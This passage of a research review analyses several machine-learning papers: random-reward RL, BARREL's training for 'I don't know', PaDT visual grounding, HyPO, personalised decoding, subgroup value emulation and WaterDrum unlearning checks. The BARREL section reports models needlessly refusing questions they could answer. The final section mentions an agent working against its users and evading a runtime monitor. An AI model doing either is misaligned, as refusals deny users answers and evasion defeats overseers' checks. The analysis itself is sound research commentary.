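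It is also unclear whether the rewards matter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) cites contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On newly generated calculations, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination explains its own results, and argues that training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Another explanation is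 that clipping, a limit on the size of each update, favours whatever the model already tends to do.

SPIRAL's controls answer this objection only in part:

- **Fixed opponents.** After Kuhn poker against Mistral or Gemini models, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 29.6 or 33.4, below its starting score of 34.0. Self-play on the same game took it to 43.4. Reinforcement learning on game prompts is therefore not enough by itself. This result also suggests that learning the answer format can't explain everything, because the model did learn to beat Gemini.
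- **Random opponents.** Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Liu and colleagues compare this to random rewards, but the two are different, since good play still beats a random opponent more often than bad play does.
- **Other model families.** Octothinker, a Llama model with extra training on mathematics, gained 8.0 points, which is useful evidence because random rewards did little for Llama. However, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the response to random rewards depends on the model's earlier training and on the prompt, so the extra mathematics could matter here too.

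SPIRAL lacks a self-play control in which a coin toss decides who gets the +1. This matters because self-play rewards are already quite close to coin tosses, since the players are evenly matched and the deal settles many games of Kuhn poker. SPIRAL also clips its updates. The rewards clearly taught the model something about games, since its average win rate rose from 11.0% to 36.1% on larger versions that it had never trained on, such as five-by-five tic-tac-toe. It is still unknown whether the improvement in mathematics depends on these rewards.

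Others have taken up the method. *Stratagem* (2026) builds directly on SPIRAL, and *GameSmith* (2026) extends zero-sum self-play to synthesised games. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SPIRAL is limited because it replaces hand-picked problems with hand-designed games. More varied games would help with this.

### BARREL: teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Longer reasoning doesn't always help with facts. In *BARREL*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) found that five reasoning models wrote 33–137% more tokens for wrong answers than for right ones on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They identified two faulty patterns. In "last-minute guessing", the model considers several possibilities without resolving any, then abruptly picks one. In "second-thought spiraling", it finds the right answer but then reconsiders and abandons it. When asked who composed *Turandot*, one model thought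 of Puccini and then answered Prokofiev. The team examined 50 wrong answers from each of three models, and the two patterns accounted for 41 to 43 of each 50.

BARREL first tests what the model knows by asking it each question several times with different prompts. A question counts as known if at least one answer is correct. GPT-4 then writes example reasoning. For a known question, the example gives the right answer and its evidence, covers alternatives and then confirms the original answer. For an unknown question, it covers several candidates without good evidence for any and ends with "Sorry, I don't know". The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on about 2,400 examples for known questions and 800 refusals.

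In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes eight answers to each question, and training favours those with above-average rewards. A correct answer earns 1, a refusal −0.5 and a wrong answer −1. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is better than −0.5 whenever p is above 0.25. These rewards therefore discourage only guesses that are quite unlikely to be right, and an answer with a 30% chance of being right is still worth giving.

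The team tested BARREL on 3,000 questions from three sets of trivia, science and web-search questions. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the results were:

| Training | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 0.2% | 71.7% | 28.3 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 38.4% | 0.9% | 60.7% | 39.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, no credit for refusing | 47.2% | 0.3% | 52.5% | 47.5 |
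| BARREL | 40.7% | 29.7% | 29.6% | 61.6 |

The abstract says reliability rose from 39.33% to 61.48%, but 39.33% is the figure for the fine-tuned comparison, not the untrained model, and 61.48% should be 61.58%.

The reliability measure also gives a needless refusal the same credit as a justified one. Yang and colleagues' formula simplifies to a + r(1 − r), where a is the share of correct answers and r is the share of refusals. If the model in the third row refused 29.7% of questions at random, its reliability would rise from 47.5 to about 54, even though it would give fewer correct answers. BARREL does better than that because it mostly refuses questions it would have got wrong. When it answers, it is right 58% of the time, compared with 47% for the model in the third row.

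BARREL-trained models still refuse some questions they could answer. Compared with reinforcement learning that gives no credit for refusing, BARREL lowered the share of correct answers by 6.5 points on the Llama model, but only 0.1 on Qwen3-8B. Training on the example reasoning alone makes the model too cautious. After that stage, the Llama model refused the *Turandot* question, and it answered "Puccini" again only after reinforcement learning. Setting the reward for refusal too high makes the model too cautious again, while lowering it to −1 nearly eliminates refusals. Over four attempts at the same question, the BARREL-trained Llama model switched between answering and refusing in 19% of cases.

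The habit carries over to new questions. BARREL-trained models declined to answer more than 96% of a set of unanswerable questions, and their mathematics scores barely changed. But all three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the main tests used questions with short factual answers that software could check.

Another way to measure guessing is to count how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of an "I don't know" response, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. By this measure, BARREL cut the Llama model's guessing rate from nearly 100% to 50% on the main test questions. But a low rate doesn't measure how many correct answers a model withholds.

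BARREL came mainly from Tsinghua University. Its first author, Junxiao Yang, was also a student at CFAR, and co-authors Caishun Chen, Tiantian He and Ong Yew Soon are based there.

### Patch-as-Decodable-Token: pointing instead of writing coordinates

Most multimodal models locate an object by writing the corners of a box as text. The model may write a coordinate such as 489 as three separate tokens, 4, 8 and 9, none of which has any connection to what is in the picture. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Patch-as-Decodable-Token*, added tokens that refer directly to pieces of the image. Suppose a user asks for "the cat the woman is holding":

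1. The image encoder divides the picture into small patches and produces a vector for each. It merges neighbouring patches in groups of four, and several of the merged patches cover the cat.
2. A small module turns each merged patch's vector into a "visual reference token" and adds it to the model's vocabulary for this picture only.
3. The model writes its answer as usual, but at each step it can choose a word or a patch. After "refers to", it picks five patches on the cat.
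4. A small decoder takes the model's internal vectors for those five tokens and produces a box, a mask (the exact outline of the cat) and a confidence score.

Training on five patches per object works better than training on all of them. The software picks the five at random and doesn't penalise the model for scoring other patches on the same object higher. When Su and colleagues trained on every patch instead, accuracy on one test fell from 93.2% to 49.1%.

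PaDT is built on two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. PaDT Pro is a version trained on all the tasks together. In the table, "locating" means drawing a box around a described object, "outlining" means producing its mask, and "detection" means finding all objects of given types in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Model | Locating | Outlining | Detection |
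|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 85.0 | – | 13.7 |
| VLM-R1, 3 billion | 86.3 | – | 19.2 |
| PaDT, 3 billion | 90.0 | 73.4 | 34.0 |
| PaDT Pro, 3 billion | 93.6 | 79.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 86.6 | – | 18.2 |
| PaDT, 7 billion | 90.1 | 75.8 | 36.5 |
| PaDT Pro, 7 billion | 94.5 | 84.1 | 39.0 |
| InternVL3, 78 billion | 91.4 | – | – |

The best competing 7-billion-parameter system scored 74.7 on outlining, using a separate segmentation model. According to the paper, both 3-billion-parameter versions beat the 78-billion-parameter InternVL3 at locating objects, but only PaDT Pro has a higher average score.

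The fairest comparison for PaDT is with Qwen2.5-VL fine-tuned to write coordinates. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 88.7 on one locating test and 17.1 on detection, while PaDT scored 93.2 and 34.0. The new output format and decoder therefore make a large difference, especially when a picture contains many objects. Training on COCO also matters. A PaDT model trained only on a different collection scored 16.9 on COCO detection, not far above the original Qwen's 13.7. PaDT Pro's locating scores should be treated with some caution because the test pictures come from COCO's training set. Unless the team removed those pictures, joint training would have included them with their boxes marked.

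PaDT can also write captions that point to each object they mention. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 1.45 on a standard measure of caption quality, compared with 0.39 for Qwen2.5-VL. However, a larger Qwen model wrote the reference captions, and PaDT had trained on other captions in the same style. Su and colleagues acknowledge that specialised vision models remain better at plain detection, so PaDT is most useful where a system needs to both discuss a picture and locate objects in it.

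Patch-as-Decodable-Token has the weakest connection to CFAR of the three papers. Its first author, Yongyi Su, was visiting I²R from South China University of Technology, and the paper lists every A*STAR author under I²R. The link to CFAR is co-author Nancy Chen, the MERaLiON researcher.

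## Alignment and safety: preferences, personal and cultural values, and data removal

BARREL can reward correct answers because software can check them. Most requests have no single correct answer, so developers also train models on pairs of answers in which the better one is labeled. HyPO changes a standard method for this training. Other papers with CFAR authors study whether a model can adapt to one user, whether it can reproduce the values of a demographic group, and how to check that a model no longer depends on data its owner has withdrawn.

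### HyPO: when the reference model is wrong

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses two copies of a language model: one that the training changes, and a frozen "reference", usually the model as it was before preference training. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, each copy has a gap Δ:

Δ = log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)

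Here π is the probability that the copy gives to an answer, so the gap is negative when the rejected answer is the more probable one. With Δθ for the model in training, Δref for the reference and β for a constant, DPO minimises

L = −log σ(β(Δθ − Δref)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Each pair changes the model in proportion to a weight, w = σ(−β(Δθ − Δref)). The weight shrinks as the model's gap, Δθ, rises above the reference's, Δref, which keeps the model from moving far from the reference.

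Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO can reduce the weight too early, while the model still ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one. Suppose that β is 1, the reference gap is −2 and the current gap is −1. The model still gives the rejected answer about 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one, but it already does better than the reference, so the weight is σ(−1), or 0.27. With a reference gap of zero, the weight would be σ(1), or 0.73. The team's experiments used a β of 0.01 or 0.1, so the gaps would have to be 10 to 100 times larger to give these weights. Gaps that large are possible because an answer's log-probability adds up over all its tokens.

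HyPO replaces the reference gap, Δref, with max{0, Δref}, so a gap of −2 becomes zero. When the gap is positive, HyPO works exactly like DPO. In UltraFeedback, a training set of about 61,000 pairs, around 45% of the pairs had a negative reference gap even with the best of three reference models.

In a comparison with DPO on Llama 3 8B under identical settings, HyPO raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 55.9% to 60.4%, and its answers beat DPO's 56% of the time. The team then compared HyPO with eight other methods. The scores below show how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred each method's answers to those of a GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length. SimPO uses no reference model.

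| Starting model | AlpacaEval: DPO | SimPO | HyPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 32.8 | 7.9 | 11.2 | 13.9 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 38.9 | 15.4 | 20.5 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 31.5 | 32.1 | 35.2 |

The paper reports that HyPO improves on DPO by an average of 41.2% in relative terms, or about 9 percentage points. The new rule accounts for only part of this gain. In the main runs, HyPO also used a reference model that the team had already trained with SimPO, and a fixed extra margin that the model had to exceed. Without these two additions, HyPO's average lead over DPO on AlpacaEval with Llama 3 falls from 8.9 points to 4.7, and its score is about level with SimPO's (36.8 against 36.5). The rule itself adds almost no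 training time, but the stronger reference model requires a full SimPO run first.

Some of the gain also seems to come from longer answers. On the Mistral instruct model, HyPO beats SimPO by 7.9 points before the length correction and by 0.5 after it. Longer answers have lower total probabilities, so some pairs probably have a negative reference gap just because the preferred answer is longer. HyPO trains harder on those pairs.

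Ignoring the reference has another drawback. When the label is wrong and the reference is right, as could happen in the example above, HyPO would push the model towards the worse answer nearly three times as hard as DPO. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which is a good reason to stay with DPO when the labels are unreliable. They found no loss on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

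Most of the team works outside CFAR, including the first and last authors, who are at the University of Sydney. Xingrui Yu and Tsang are the authors from the centre, and Yuan is a former CFAR student.

### Steering a model towards one user

HyPO fits a model to a single set of preferences, but users differ, and personalisation was one of the aims in Tsang's 2024 essay. Fine-tuning a separate model for every user would cost too much. A cheaper approach trains a reward model with a small component for each user, then uses it to steer a shared language model as it writes. At each step, this "reward-guided decoding" takes the most probable next tokens and picks the token v with the highest value of

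log π(v | text so far) + λ·r(v | text so far)

where r is the user's reward and λ sets its influence.

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it scores the user's preferred answer higher. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that this accuracy poorly predicts how well the reward model guides a language model as it generates text, a process called decoding. A reward model normally learns from finished answers, but decoding requires scores for partial ones, and a good answer and a bad one may begin with the same words. Decoding also searches for high-scoring tokens, so it tends to find those the reward model overrates.

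To measure the problem, the team defined policy accuracy, which uses the same pairs of answers but ranks them by the combined formula above, summed over all the tokens. On a set of summaries, one method, MPU, had a ranking accuracy of 76.8%. When it guided a 1.7-billion-parameter model, policy accuracy was 55.1%, below the 64.6% that the model reached with no reward. For another method, LoRE, accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.6% for ranking to 81.0% for policy. Across methods, the correlation between the two measures was weak, at 0.08 to 0.31 on a scale where 1 means the same order. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the model trained with it. Ranking is also still hard when preferences are personal. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76%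 in every domain.

Policy accuracy still only measures how well a model ranks existing answers. Rezk and colleagues therefore built Pref-LaMP, a benchmark of researchers' abstracts and the titles they wrote for them. Each preference pair contains the researcher's own title, which is preferred, and the title of a similar abstract, which is rejected. The model must write a title for a new abstract, and the team compares it with the real title using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the two share. The simplest competing method added eight examples of the researcher's past preferences to the prompt, chosen for their similarity to the new abstract.

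| Model size | No personalisation | Best reward-guided method | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

For models with 3 billion parameters or more, putting examples in the prompt worked better than every reward-guided method, by about 3 points at 7 billion. The reward model's ranking accuracy made no visible difference to the results. At 7 billion parameters, titles generated using reward models with accuracies of 65.6% and 85.0% scored 45.97 and 45.96. A reward model's scores for its own results are an even worse guide to title quality. By its own scores, the GenARM method improved 99.8% of the 7-billion-parameter model's titles, but those titles were slightly further from the real ones than titles written without it.

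The comparison favours prompting at larger sizes, because every reward model had only 0.5 billion parameters while prompting used the full 7-billion-parameter model. It also isn't clear how personal the task is, since the reward model that scored 85.0% had no information about individual users. It presumably did well because a title from another paper is often wrong for anybody. None of the baselines put other researchers' titles in the prompt, so part of the 3-point gain may come from showing the model what academic titles look like. The result is still convincing as practical advice, because a developer can try a few examples in the prompt before building anything more complicated.

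Rezk is at the University of Edinburgh and A*STAR. Two of the seven authors, Xun Xu and Nancy Chen, are current CFAR scientists.

### Predicting what a group would answer

A service may know a user's age or religion but have no examples of what that user likes. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can infer values from such labels. The team used the World Values Survey, in which 2,012 people in Singapore answered questions about religion, politics, trust and other subjects. They kept 214 questions and defined 98 groups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, alone or in pairs. The model had to answer as a typical member of each group, such as a Singaporean who is Chinese and Buddhist. An answer counted as correct if it matched the group's most common one.

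GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time. Seven open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters averaged 45.0%, and fine-tuning them on the answers of 50 groups raised their average to 62.4% on the other 48 groups. SEA-LION v3 was the best of the seven before fine-tuning, at 53.0%, but came fifth afterwards, at 64.2%. Sailor2, another Southeast Asian model, reached 72.0% after fine-tuning.

The 17.4-point gain may overstate how well models can work out the values of a new group from those of related groups. The groups were new, but all 214 questions were in the training data, and on 49 of them every group had the same most common answer. A model could improve a great deal by learning the usual Singaporean answer to each question and ignoring the persona. The main results lack a baseline that does this, so they don't show how much the models learned about particular groups. The gain also barely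 carried over to conversation. When the models explained their views in free text, their win rate against GPT-4.1 on values rose by 2.2 points.

Before fine-tuning, the models did better for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. Tan and colleagues report that fine-tuning narrowed the accuracy gap between groups from 0.240 to 0.179 but widened the gap in average error from 0.280 to 0.336. Average error takes into account how far a wrong answer is from the right one. The researchers calculated each gap as the difference between the best and worst groups' scores, divided by the larger score.

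This result depends on using a relative measure. Measuring the gaps by simple subtraction reverses both findings for groups defined by age and ethnicity: the accuracy gap grew from 10.8 to 12.5 points, and the error gap shrank from 0.081 to 0.070. By either measure, all of these groups improved and older Malays remained badly served. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 55.2% for Malays aged 55–64 and from 48.5% to 67.7% for Chinese Singaporeans aged 25–34. Small samples may explain some of the difference. The survey had only 46 Malays aged 55–64, so two or three people could change the "correct" answer to a question.

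A model that correctly predicts a group's most common answer may still be misaligned with most of its members. If 30% of a group choose 10 on a ten-point scale and no other score is as common, the correct prediction is 10, although 70% chose something lower. Applying this prediction to an individual would be stereotyping. Tan and colleagues make a similar point and warn that the same technique could produce targeted propaganda or fake grassroots support. Fine-tuning also made models less likely to refuse sensitive questions, such as whether domestic violence is justifiable, which helps with imitating a survey but isn't obviously an improvement in an assistant. The method is better suited to showing developers where a model is wrong about a community. For personalisation, examples from the user are a safer basis than a demographic label.

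The first author, Bryan Tan, is a CFAR student at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Zhengyuan Liu and Chen work in the centre's Ethical and Trust AI group, and three other authors are at Microsoft Research Asia.

### WaterDrum: checking that a model has unlearned data

Personal examples in a prompt are easy to delete, but data used in training is not. Retraining the model without the data would remove its influence completely, at great expense. Unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing model, and someone then has to check whether they worked. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *WaterDrum*, proposed a check based on watermarks:

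1. Each data owner has a secret key. A language model paraphrases the owner's text, and the key slightly shifts its choice of words.
2. The developer trains on the paraphrased text, and the trained model's own output picks up the same statistical pattern.
3. After unlearning, the owner prompts the model with material from the withdrawn text and uses the key to measure the pattern. The score should be close to 0 if the data has no more influence. The team scaled it so that the model scored 1 before unlearning.

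Other checks compare the model's output with the withdrawn text, which is misleading when that text overlaps with the remaining training data. Suppose two newspapers report the same football match and one withdraws its article. A model that never saw the withdrawn article can still write something very similar because it learned from the other. A model retrained without the withdrawn text would show how much similarity to expect. With that comparison, even ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, tracked unlearning well, including on exact duplicates. The objection is that anyone who has a retrained model no longer needs unlearning.

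Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 8,000 scientific abstracts in 20 subject categories, each standing for one data owner, and withdrew one category. They measured how often a metric scored a text still in use higher than a withdrawn one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the remaining data contained exact copies of the withdrawn abstracts, WaterDrum reached 0.96 and ROUGE 0.33.

That comparison overstates the value of the detector, because the ROUGE score came from a model trained on ordinary text. When the team trained on watermarked text instead, ROUGE reached 0.98, because paraphrasing with different keys had made the wording of the two copies different enough to tell them apart. WaterDrum's main advantage is that it shows how much data remains. When the team retrained models with varying shares of the withdrawn data, the WaterDrum score rose almost exactly in proportion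 to the share included (R² of 0.96 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). The R² for ROUGE on watermarked text was 0.68 to 0.77.

The team also used WaterDrum to test four unlearning methods, and none came close to matching retraining. Two removed the withdrawn data but also most of the influence of the data meant to be kept. The other two preserved some of that influence but left much of the withdrawn data in place.

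WaterDrum works only if the owners watermarked their text before training, so it can't check models that already exist. Lu and colleagues call this requirement a "slight inconvenience". That may be fair for routine documents, but a novelist or a newspaper would have to publish a machine's paraphrase instead of the original. A low score also doesn't prove that a model has forgotten a fact, because the watermark is in the wording. A model could lose the wording and still give out somebody's phone number. WaterDrum is therefore better suited to copyright and licensing disputes than to privacy.

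### The balance of the centre's safety research

A*STAR's 2026 lists for ICLR, ICML, ACL and EMNLP contain 64 CFAR papers. By a rough count, 20 of them concern safety, alignment, privacy or fairness. The most common topic among these is attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Culture and fairness have become a second focus, mostly through Chen's group. A*STAR CFAR describes one such study, on hiring in Singapore, in which researchers gave 18 language models 4,100 versions of 100 neutral résumés. The models inferred applicants' demographics from details irrelevant to the job, and their decisions differed systematically between groups.

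No title or summary in the four lists mentions deception by models or loss of human control. The closest work limits what AI agents can do. Safety Sidecar, on A*STAR's ACL list, is a separate module that checks an agent's work while the agent runs and intervenes when it finds a problem. PrivAgentFlow divides a web agent's task into steps and restricts the personal data available at each one. These limits could also help contain an agent deliberately working against its users. However, the summary of Safety Sidecar describes errors in reasoning and retrieval, and an agent that tries to avoid detection would be much harder to catch.

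The centre publishes considerably more on making agents capable, with at least six papers in the lists on this topic. Among them, EvoCF, on A*STAR's ICML list, helps groups of agents plan together by learning from their failures. MARS, at ACL, is a framework in which an agent improves its own instructions.
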